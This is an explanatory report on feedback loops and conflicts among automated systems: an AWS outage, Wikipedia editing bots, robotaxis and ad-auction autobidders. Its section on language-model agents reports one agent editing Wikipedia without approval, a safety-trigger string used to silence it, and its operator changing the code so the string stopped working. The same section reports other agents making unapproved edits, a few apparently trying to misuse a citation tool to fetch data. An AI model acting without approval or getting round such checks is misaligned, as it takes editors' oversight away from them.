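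Next, the program that sends network settings to newly started virtual machines developed a backlog, so new machines could start before their network connections worked. A separate system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, put some of these new machines into service too early. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing, even when the equipment was healthy. Automation removed machines from service after each failure and returned them after each success.

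The constant switching put more load on the health-checking system and slowed it down. The delays triggered another safety mechanism, an automatic failover, which removed working capacity by directing traffic away from a data-centre zone that seemed broken. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped. Each mechanism was meant to protect customers from broken machines, but together they took healthy ones out of service. Failed health checks also led other automation to shut down machines that supported Lambda, a service for running customers' code, while EC2 still had trouble starting replacements.

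The outage continued for more than eleven and a half hours after DynamoDB recovered. Feedback loops caused only part of that delay. Ordinary backlogs, which drain steadily once a system has enough capacity, also prolonged it, as did the limits that engineers had imposed and then lifted cautiously. But the lease collapse came first and delayed the later steps.

Amazon owned every system involved, so its engineers could break the connections between them by restarting machines and disabling automation. They still took nearly two hours to begin the measures that cleared the lease queue. Afterwards AWS promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to slow incoming work when the queue for network settings grows too long. It also planned to test how the lease program recovers at scale.

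### A partial parallel in 2026

GitHub, which hosts software projects, had an outage of almost eight hours on 17 August 2026. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a new peak in traffic overloaded the machines that distribute it. One component had reached its limit and failed to add capacity automatically because the scaling rule tracked the wrong measurement. The failure spread until four traffic-distributing machines had reached their own limits and users could no longer log in reliably.

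As at AWS, automation that should have absorbed the problem did not, and overload in one place caused failures in others. But a spreading overload is a metastable failure only if something like retries sustains it after the traffic peak has passed, and the cause GitHub gave does not establish that this happened.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who has studied many incident reports, says most major cloud incidents fall into three areas, one of which is overload. His *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (2026) also includes the subsystems that companies add for reliability among the risks that will never disappear. Lists of outages usually don't show how often those subsystems end up in loops. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), for example, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Those are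 mostly triggers, and retries could still have kept an outage going for hours after a cooling problem started it.

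## Do Wikipedia's editing bots really fight each other?

Wikipedia's bots often undo one another's edits, but most of these reversals are routine maintenance, and at most a few per cent are real fights. Two research teams studied overlapping records and formed nearly opposite impressions.

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the encyclopedia from its own account. Bots remove vandalism, check spelling, greet newcomers and repair links. They usually make up less than 0.1% of an edition's users, but in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across the language editions.

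On English Wikipedia, a bot's operator needs approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers. The bot policy requires the task to be harmless and useful, and other editors must agree to it. A member of the group typically allows a short trial first, and the operator checks the results. Bots should normally make no more than 20 edits a minute. Operators must repair any damage their bots cause, and administrators can block a bot that runs without approval.

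A revert is an edit that undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. To find reverts, researchers compute a short code from the full text of each version. If two versions have the same code, the later edit restored the earlier text. This method works for millions of pages in any language, but it doesn't show why an editor restored the text.

### What the first study counted

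Tsvetkova and colleagues identified 1,549 bots and counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over the decade, a bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times on English Wikipedia, 24 times on German Wikipedia and 185 times on Portuguese Wikipedia. People on English Wikipedia reverted one another only 3 times on average, but they edited far less than bots, and reverts made up a larger share of their edits. Adjusting for the number of edits removes the gap between the German and Portuguese bots.

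Bots typically took about a month to respond to each other, because they work through articles systematically and at limited speed. The gaps between people's reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other in turn. Between people, one editor usually did all the reverting.

To compare these exchanges, the researchers drew a line for each pair of editors. The line starts at zero, rises one step whenever the first editor reverts the second, and falls one step whenever the second reverts the first. If one editor makes all of eight reverts, the line climbs to 8. If the two take turns, it keeps returning to zero. An algorithm then sorted the pairs with more than five reverts into four types, according to how quickly the reverts followed one another, how one-sided they were and how often the two editors alternated:

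| Type | Pattern of reverts | Shape of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fast unbalanced | One editor does nearly all the reverting, quickly | Steep climb |
| Slow unbalanced | One editor does nearly all the reverting, slowly | Gentle climb |
| Somewhat balanced | Both revert, with some alternation | Somewhat jagged |
| Well balanced | Both revert about equally and often alternate | Very jagged, centred on zero |

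Pairs of bots were slower and more balanced than pairs of people. The four types are mainly useful for comparison, since one of the two statistical checks suggested that the data do not form clear groups.

The lines also combine a pair's reverts across all articles. One bot might revert another on the page about Estonia, and the second might revert the first a month later on the page about Niels Bohr. The line would go up and down even though neither bot had responded to the other's revert.

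Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from "Japan" in English to "Japon" in French. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the editions had slightly different naming rules and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. In support, they found that the same few bots made most of the reverts in every edition, often on the same articles, whereas people tended to fight over local topics that differed between languages. This evidence shows that the reverts crossed language borders, but bots updating their links after somebody renamed an article would produce much the same pattern.

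### Reading the edits in context

Geiger and Halfaker repeated the study with newer data in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). They collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016, about 562,000 of them in articles. Half of the reverts in articles came more than 62 days after the original edit. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article.

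The two researchers, who each had more than ten years' experience of Wikipedia, read individual cases to find out what the bots had been doing. They also consulted the bots' approval requests, editors' discussions and the rules in force at the time. One case involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, which the first study's team had mentioned to journalists as an example of conflict.

In July 2008, an editor renamed the article "Japan-United States relations", replacing the hyphen with a longer dash. The old title became a redirect, a page that sends readers to the current title. In February 2009, a second editor added spaces around the dash, so the oldest title led to a page that redirected readers again. Xqbot corrected this within five hours by pointing the oldest title directly at the newest one. Seven months later, a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect back to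 the unspaced title.

DarknessBot had restored exactly the text that Xqbot had replaced, so its edit counts as a revert. But the two bots ran the same code for this task, and either could have made the other's correction. DarknessBot also fixed other redirects to the article within a few minutes, which produced 24 more reverts. One person's decision about two spaces led to 25 apparent clashes between bots. There was no feedback loop, because both bots were responding to editors who renamed the article, and would have had nothing to correct if the renaming had stopped.

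Geiger and Halfaker had hundreds of thousands of cases, too many to read this way, so they used edit summaries, the short notes in which bots describe their task. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to recognise different kinds of work, checked random samples of the matches, then examined the unmatched edits and added more patterns.

Fixing redirects and maintaining language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. The researchers estimated that at most 4% were real conflicts, even if every revert they couldn't classify was one. Their narrower estimate was about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. It excludes the types of work they had judged routine and counts only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots that clashed more than once on the same page.

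### Two real fights

FrescoBot and Mathbot did fight, over a detail that readers couldn't see. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and wrote each link with the article's name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot removed the unnecessary second name, and Mathbot put it back at its next daily update. The exchange lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts. Mathbot's trial could easily have missed such a slow loop, since FrescoBot might not have visited during the trial.

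A much faster fight began in July 2016. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links no longer worked, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. They made 41 reverts in four days on an article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations, and 396 across 15 pages.

Both exchanges were repeating loops. In each case a programmer fixed the problem after other editors pointed it out, and the programmers had no quarrel with each other. A stopping rule, such as a limit of three identical changes to a page, would have ended either exchange sooner.

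The second fight also shows a weakness in classifying edits by their summaries. While Cyberbot II was deleting references, it still wrote in its edit summaries that it was "rescuing" them. The researchers knew of this problem and checked samples of the actual changes, but some fights may still have been misclassified as maintenance.

### What the revert counts can show

The two studies differ most over the language links. Geiger and Halfaker treat nearly all of that work as routine, because the bots were following people's decisions to rename articles. If some of the bots were enforcing incompatible naming rules, as Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected, the estimate of 4% could be too low. But only about 6% of all the reverts in articles came from exchanges in which two bots reverted each other on the same page, so even if every one of those was a fight, the great majority of reverts were not.

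The 6% figure could exclude fights in which several bots took turns or a bot undid only part of an edit. Geiger and Halfaker also know English Wikipedia much better than the other editions. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Halfaker still did, but they published their data and code for others to check.

Tsvetkova and colleagues can fairly claim that well-meant bots with different owners sometimes undo each other's work for years without anyone planning it, and the Mathbot case is a clear example. They also acknowledged that such disagreements were a small part of what bots did. Geiger and Halfaker put reverts of other bots at 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles. If at most 4% of those reverts were conflicts, real fights made up at most about one in 2,500 bot edits to articles.

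The evidence is weaker for the first study's broader conclusion that bots interact as unpredictably and inefficiently as people do. Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict that Wikipedia's editors had not already noticed and resolved, although the Mathbot case took them more than two years.

Bots can repeatedly undo each other's edits on a single page and still be doing useful work. On the page where English Wikipedia's editors report vandals, one bot adds a report and another removes it after an administrator has dealt with it. This page alone produced 54,946 reverts between bots, which would look like an enormous fight to someone who saw only a list of reverts. To recognise a harmful loop, a researcher needs to know what triggered each edit and whether the exchange achieved anything. The same is true when AI agents undo each other's code.

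*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student project by Newcomb and Mangane, reached a similar conclusion about four busy bots. Two of them mostly reverted their own edits, for example to update a list. A third had malfunctioned, and people were undoing its mistakes. When people reverted the fourth bot's edits to articles, they also undid another person's edit 93% of the time. But the project counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so it would have missed a slow fight like Mathbot's.

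### How Wikidata removed most of the work

Until 2013, every Wikipedia article stored its own links to articles on the same topic in other languages. If a topic had articles in 100 languages, each needed 99 links, for a total of 9,900. Renaming one article made 99 links out of date, and bots had to correct them in each language edition.

Wikidata, a shared database, replaced these lists with one central record for each topic. A topic with articles in 100 languages now needs 100 entries, and changing an article's title requires only one correction. Bots no longer had to keep thousands of separate copies consistent, which removed most of the occasions for undoing each other's edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict they had observed on Wikipedia had stopped, but they left open whether it had continued on Wikidata.

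The old lists still had to be removed. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from English Wikipedia in 20 days, deleting links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator had obtained approval from many language editions beforehand. By the first study's measure, this cleanup would still have been the worst bot fight in Wikipedia's history.

Reverts between bots in English Wikipedia's articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. On Chinese Wikipedia they fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. The clean-up also made fights look rarer in Geiger and Halfaker's data, because it added many harmless reverts to the total. But the effect is modest, since the fights they identified made up 1.39% of the reverts in English articles, and leaving out 2013 would raise that to about 2.3% at most.

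Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators of bots that handle language links should now add the links on Wikidata wherever possible. The bots may remove a link from an English article only if it is already on Wikidata.

### Language-model agents on Wikipedia

Language-model agents don't fit easily into rules written for bots with one narrow task. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built with Anthropic's Claude, wrote several new articles without approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the agent confirmed that it was an AI when they raised the issue. One editor silenced it with a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account.

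About a week later, the agent answered a question on its own discussion page, where blocked accounts can usually still write. An editor tried the string again, but it had no effect, and the agent posted a complaint about the editor's conduct. The editor then found evidence that the agent's operator had changed its code between the two attempts. This resembles the start of an arms race, although people made the changes on both sides.

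Later that month, editors adopted a stricter guideline. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the old guideline banned only new articles written from scratch by AI, while the new one also bans AI-generated text in existing articles. Editors may still use language models to suggest improvements to their own writing.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Almost all were tests on pages that general readers don't see (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). A few were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026).

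In these incidents, agents came into conflict with Wikipedia's editors and rules, not with one another. Fights between agents could be harder to find than the older bot fights. Both studies of reverts relied on bots having identifiable accounts, but an undisclosed agent editing at a human pace would look like a person in the same records.

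## What happens when robotaxis react to one another?

Robotaxis that react to one another have so far mostly made noise and blocked streets. In the best-documented example, in San Francisco in 2024, cars from one company honked at each other at night and later backed up one after another in a queue. More recent standoffs look similar on video, but in several of them the cars may have been responding to the same obstacle rather than to each other.

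### The honking parking lot

On 28 July 2024 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began using a rented lot at Second and Harrison streets, where its cars parked and recharged between rides. The lot usually filled at about 4 a.m., and the cars then honked for up to an hour, according to The Verge's *A nightly Waymo robotaxi parking lot honkfest is waking San Francisco neighbors*. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived next door, livestreamed the lot to viewers from as far away as Europe.

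Waymo had recently added a feature that sounded the horn when another vehicle reversed too close to one of its cars. The company told CBS News that the feature had worked well in the city, but that it hadn't expected so much honking in its own lots (*Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*).

The honking feature was meant for human drivers. Waymo director Vishay Nihalani explained that honking reduces collisions with distracted people, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. A horn may prompt a distracted person to brake, but it adds little to what a Waymo car has already detected with sensors facing in every direction.

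A full lot also triggers the feature far more often than a street does, because the cars have less room and must manoeuvre more. More cars also make more possible pairs (3 with three cars, 276 with 24), though only neighbouring cars can get too close. When The Verge's reporter watched the livestream, there were three cars in the lot and no honking. A video from one of the noisy nights shows more than two dozen cars.

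The honking in the lot may not have been a feedback loop. One car reversed and another honked, but a loop would also require the reversing car to respond to the horn, and none of the reports describes that. If it didn't respond, the neighbours were hearing many separate reactions.

### Two fixes and a queue

Waymo changed the software in August, and the honking in the lot stopped. But on the first night after the change, several cars missed the lot and drove into a cul-de-sac beside Tung's building, where they backed up and started honking. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its cars.

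After a couple of quiet days at Waymo's San Francisco depot, so many robotaxis returned at once that a queue formed in the street. The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* describes how one car reversed towards those waiting behind it. The next car honked and backed up, which made the one behind it do the same, and so on down the line.

Here the cars were reacting to one another's movements. Each reversal caused about one more, so the disturbance travelled along the queue without growing. It had to stop at the last car, so in a queue of ten, one reversal could cause at most nine others. Strictly, this is a chain reaction, and it would become a repeating loop only if the cars closed up again and the first one had to reverse once more.

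The Verge suggested that the restrictions Waymo had set for the lot didn't apply in the street. If so, the first two fixes covered only particular places, and the rule about reversing vehicles still applied wherever enough Waymo cars gathered. A more general fix would be for each car to recognise other Waymos and not honk at them. Waymo said it would love to have this feature (Pena, 2024, *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*).

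Nihalani apologised on Tung's livestream on 19 August and said all the cars now had an update to solve the problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. The harm was several weeks of broken sleep, and the reports mention no collisions or injuries.

### The power outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at or in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

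Waymo (2026) explained the stalls in a filing to California's transport regulator. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Answers usually come promptly, but that evening requests arrived faster than the assistants could handle them.

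The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights fail, with little effect on Waymo's cars |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
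| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so most crossings did not end in a long stop.

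### How much of the stalling was interaction?

Much of it began as a shared response to the dark traffic lights, since every car had the same instructions for them. A Waymo alone in the city might also have stopped and asked for help, but it would probably have received an answer within moments because no other cars would have been waiting. The cars therefore affected one another mainly through the assistants they shared.

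Suppose the assistants can answer 50 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant. Unlike the backlog in a retry storm, this one can't exceed the number of cars, as long as each waiting car has only one request open.

A feedback loop may also have formed on the road. Waymo acknowledged in its blog post that slow answers contributed to congestion. In its filing, it listed congestion and waiting behind another stationary vehicle among the possible causes of the 1,593 stops. A stalled car could therefore hold up traffic, which would stall more cars. But Waymo didn't separate the stops by cause, so we can't tell from the total how often this happened.

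Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats every car as independent. He also speculates that a poorly managed queue for remote help could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of assistants would cause.

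The city's records offer only limited evidence that the cars reacted to one another. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and a quarter of the 42 involved more than one such car. But when several cars stopped at the same dark junction, each may have been waiting for an answer to its own request rather than reacting to the others.

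The times and locations of the stops would help settle the question. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first declined to give even the total, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but the city still had no access to the details.

Three months later, on 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis in China stopped simultaneously, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Cars that all stop at the same moment probably share a fault. In San Francisco, by contrast, the trouble built up over an hour, as a queue does.

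### Delays to emergency services

The San Francisco outage did more harm than the honking. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. One public transport vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. SFMTA warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Neither filing attributes an injury to the stalled cars.

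Requests to move the cars formed a second queue. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the time, the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

A Waymo attorney later told a federal safety forum that asking for confirmation, normally an extra safeguard, had been counterproductive that night. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), the company concluded that in such conditions a car should sometimes proceed without waiting for an answer. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that are out, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often.

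### Standoffs between cars

Two robotaxis can also block each other without any outage. If they meet on a street too narrow for them to pass, and each is programmed to wait until the way is clear, each keeps the other waiting. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. Human drivers usually resolve it by waving or backing up.

Identical software can make a deadlock between two cars harder to break. If both wait five seconds and then move forward, they meet and stop again. Random waiting times would help because one car would probably move first. They help programs that retry in the same way.

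A robotaxi in a standoff can be unable to reverse because another car is behind it. In a video from November 2024, described in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, two Waymos are stuck behind a delivery van. A third, facing them, has stopped while apparently trying to pass the van, and a fourth is right behind it. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two of them seemed to have hit each other, and the third had apparently stopped when it detected them. A Waymo employee came to the scene, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*.

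In October 2026 a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon-owned Zoox got stuck on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. The Chinese technology news site 快科技 reports in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that, according to the person who filmed them, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed and advanced without clearing the way. If this account is accurate, the Waymo and the Cybercab were in a repeating loop, because each attempt to make room brought them back to the same position.

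Herger (2026) argues in *First Robotaxi Triell* that encounters between robotaxis are a new problem, because companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers and other robotaxis are erratic in different ways. The honking feature supports this view because it was also designed for people.

About a week later, another Cybercab in Austin ended up between two Waymos. Its passenger said that one Waymo had turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab just as the other came up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the passenger's photographs. The standoff began with an ordinary driving error, and the second Waymo made it worse just by being behind the Cybercab.

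### Jams that only look like interaction

Robotaxis can gather in one place without forming a feedback loop. In November 2026, 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. According to *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026), the van had apparently parked in their lane, and a double solid line kept them from passing it. The first car would have stopped even if the other 22 had been elsewhere.

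In May 2026 residents of northwest Atlanta complained about empty Waymos driving around their cul-de-sacs. One told WSB-TV that 50 had come through in an hour. After someone put a children-at-play sign in the road, about eight got stuck while trying to turn around, The Independent reported. The cars may have blocked one another then, but they probably kept coming because of a shared routing instruction. Waymo said it had corrected the routing but did not specify the cause, according to Carscoops' *Dozens Of Empty Waymo Robotaxis Keep Circling An Atlanta Cul-De-Sac For Hours*.

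It is especially hard to tell from a short video whether robotaxis are reacting to one another. One from Miami Beach, reported by Miami New Times, shows two Waymos motionless at a junction for 21 seconds, which is too short to establish whether either was waiting for the other. Official counts don't list such interactions separately. Austin recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars between 2023 and March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), but the total combines collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions.

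### Why one operator can fix a loop faster

Waymo took about three weeks to quiet its parking lot, and its first two fixes didn't end the problem. It owned every car involved, so its engineers could examine both sides of an encounter, change the software for the whole fleet and close a street to all its cars. The same control was useful in November 2026, when Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall was a software update, so the cars could stay in service.

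No company has that control over a standoff between rivals. Tesla can study what its Cybercab did in Austin and reprogram it, but it would need Waymo's and Zoox's help to learn why their cars moved as they did. A change that works with Waymo's current software may also stop working after Waymo's next update. If two companies independently programmed their cars to back away, both cars could retreat, detect a clear road, and then move forward and block each other again.

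Companies could avoid this with a shared rule, for example that the car nearer to a wider part of the street must reverse. Like the header that marks automatic emails, the rule would work only if every company adopted it, which a regulator could require. San Francisco has asked California to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, test them with city agencies and disclose where their cars stall. Those measures would help in another blackout, but they don't determine which car should back up when two companies' cars meet.

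But central control also means that one company's mistake can reach every car in its fleet at once, and it doesn't guarantee that the company will notice a problem quickly. Neighbours raised the alarm about both the San Francisco parking lot and the Atlanta cul-de-sacs.

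## How do automated bidders affect each other in ad auctions?

Automated bidders affect each other through prices. When one raises its bids, others have to pay more for the same advertising slots or lose them, so they adjust their own bids. In the early 2000s, these reactions produced clear bidding cycles in search advertising. In theory, today's more elaborate bidders could also cycle, but there is little evidence from live markets.

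### From page load to advertisement

When somebody opens a web page with an advertising slot, an automated auction usually fills it while the page loads. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining bid request*, describes the steps:

- The browser asks an ad exchange, which sells slots for publishers, for an advertisement.
- The exchange sends bid requests to several buying platforms, which act for advertisers. Each request describes the page, the device and the user, and gives a minimum price.
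- Each buying platform returns a bid or declines, typically within 100 to 150 milliseconds.
- The exchange ranks the bids, notifies the winner and serves the ad.

More than 90% of spending on digital display ads went through such auctions in 2022, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023).

Advertisers use autobidders because nobody can set a price by hand in a tenth of a second. The advertiser gives the software a goal and some limits, and the software works out each bid (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*). An advertiser might ask for as many purchases as possible for $1,000 a day, at an average of no more than $2 each. If the autobidder predicts that one viewer in 100 will buy, a slot is worth 2 cents.

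The autobidder then multiplies all its valuations by a single number, the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it bids 3 cents for the 2-cent slot. Bidding above a slot's value can make sense if the winner pays less than its bid, because cheap slots then make up for expensive ones. The autobidder raises the multiplier when purchases cost less than $2 on average and lowers it when they cost more. A single multiplier is also the dominant way to keep spending within a budget, according to *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026).

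### The sawtooth at Overture

Overture, a company that Yahoo later bought, sold advertising links in search results through first-price auctions, in which advertisers paid their own bids for each click. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, give the example of two advertisers who value a click at 60 and 80 cents. The minimum bid is 5 cents. The higher bidder gets the top position and the other gets the second, which attracts fewer clicks. If they outbid each other by a cent at a time, the bids develop like this:

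| Step | 60-cent bidder | 80-cent bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 55 | 59 | 60 |
| 56 | 5 | 60 |
| 57 | 5 | 6 |

At step 56 the weaker bidder would have to pay 61 cents for a click worth 60, so it drops back to the minimum bid and takes the second position. The stronger bidder now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, and the climb restarts. On a chart, the slow rises and sudden drops form a sawtooth pattern.

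Overture offered advertisers an autobidder that worked in much this way. It raised a bid one cent at a time to get the highest position the advertiser could afford, and cut the bid when it could do so without losing rank. Edelman and Ostrovsky studied all bids in 1,000 top Overture markets from June 2002 to June 2003 and found the sawtooth pattern for most keywords, most of the time.

Each climb is an escalating loop, although the bids grow by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. The whole cycle is a repeating loop. Unlike the two booksellers' prices, the bids had a ceiling, because each advertiser told the software how much a click was worth.

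The climbs were so high partly because the autobidder aimed for position rather than profit. Edelman and Ostrovsky use an estimate that the second position gets 77.7% as many clicks as the first. At 5 cents a click, the weaker bidder makes a profit of 55 cents per click in second position, which is equivalent to about 43 cents (0.777 × 55) for each click it would get at the top. The top position earns more than that only if it costs 17 cents a click or less. A program that compared the two profits would have dropped back at that point, making the cycle shorter but not ending it.

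With only one position for sale, the price would average about 32 cents over a cycle. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, the 80-cent bidder would pay 60 cents every time. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated much smaller losses in Overture's real markets by comparing its revenue with what it might have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. In a VCG auction, advertisers pay for the losses their presence causes other bidders, so they gain nothing by bidding less than a click is worth to them.

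For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, the VCG auction would have earned over 7% more. But across all keywords it would have earned about a third less, so the data do not show that the cycles cost Overture money overall. The researchers thought the popular keywords were more relevant because competition for valuable keywords was growing. They also used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value of a click. That estimate may be too low, which would understate the loss.

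### What second-price rules changed

Google and Yahoo later used auctions based on second-price rules. Under these rules, if a rival bids 60 cents, an advertiser who bids 80 pays about 60 and can't save money by cutting its bid to 61. This removes the reason for the sudden drops. But when several positions are for sale, an advertiser may still prefer to bid low and take a cheaper position.

In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten keywords on both search engines about every seven minutes for 12 days. The median stay at the top was 14 minutes. For "mesothelioma", a cancer linked to asbestos, two websites kept replacing each other on Yahoo. For "car rent", the travel site Travelocity stayed on top throughout. Keywords whose top ad changed often contributed far more stays, so the median makes many keywords look less stable than they were. The researchers had only the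 rankings, not the bids, so they couldn't rule out technical causes for the changes.

### The return to first-price auctions

Almost all major exchanges for display ads, such as banners, had switched back to first-price auctions by 2020, according to *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020). If a slot is worth $10 to an advertiser and the next-highest bid is $1, a bid of $10 wins but leaves no profit, while a bid of $1.01 leaves $8.99. Bidders therefore try to bid just enough to win, which means predicting their rivals' bids. *Price Manipulability in First-Price Auctions* (2022) cites Overture as a warning that bidders who have to learn this way may keep changing their bids and make the system unstable.

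The field data suggest a single adjustment rather than repeated cycles. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) compares publishers on the Xandr exchange that switched auction formats at different times. Prices jumped after the switch, then eased as bidders learned to bid less. But the study used daily revenue, which would hide cycles as fast as those at Overture, where bids could rise and fall within hours.

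Two other differences should make sawtooth cycles less common in display advertising. On Overture, the same keyword was always for sale, and the autobidder could calculate exactly how far to raise or cut a bid. In a display auction, each slot comes with a different viewer, and the software has to estimate what price will win.

The information bidders receive may also matter. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) simulated bidding in 10,000 auctions drawn from an exchange's logs and varied how it told bidders the price they would need to pay. Bids cycled only when this feedback was calculated with the VCG formula.

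### How autobidders could cycle

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, modelled autobidders that buy as much as they can while meeting a target return on their spending. In one of their examples, three autobidders, A, B and C, compete in second-price auctions. Each usually wins one slot and comes second for another, and the second-highest bid sets the winner's price. A's bids determine what B pays, B's determine what C pays, and C's determine what A pays:

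1. A raises its multiplier, so B pays more.
2. B misses its target and lowers its multiplier, so C pays less.
3. C now has room to spare and raises its multiplier, so A pays more.
4. A lowers its multiplier, and the same changes go round in reverse.

The effect that returns to A opposes A's original change, so this is damping feedback. But the effect takes time to travel round the ring, and the multipliers keep swinging instead of settling.

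In a ring of four autobidders, an increase in A's multiplier lowers B's, raises C's and lowers D's. A then pays less and raises its multiplier again, so the feedback amplifies the original increase. Eventually A and C have high multipliers and B and D have low ones, or the reverse, depending on where they started. In the simulations, rings with an odd number of bidders cycled, while those with an even number settled into one of two stable states. With three rings of three linked together, the bids followed a pattern that never exactly repeated.

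Two autobidders always settle in this model, but a small initial advantage can determine who gets what. Suppose that the first advertiser values slot X at $2 and slot Y at $1, the second values them the other way round, and each wants at least a dollar of value for every dollar spent. Two outcomes meet both targets:

| Outcome | First advertiser | Second advertiser | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
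| Balanced | Wins X, worth $2, for $2 | Wins Y, worth $2, for $2 | $4 |
| Lopsided | Wins both, worth $3, for $3 | Wins nothing | $3 |

In the lopsided outcome, the first advertiser gets X for $1 and uses the saving to pay $2 for Y, which it values at $1. The balanced outcome is unstable because if one autobidder's multiplier is slightly higher than the other's, the difference grows until that bidder can win both slots.

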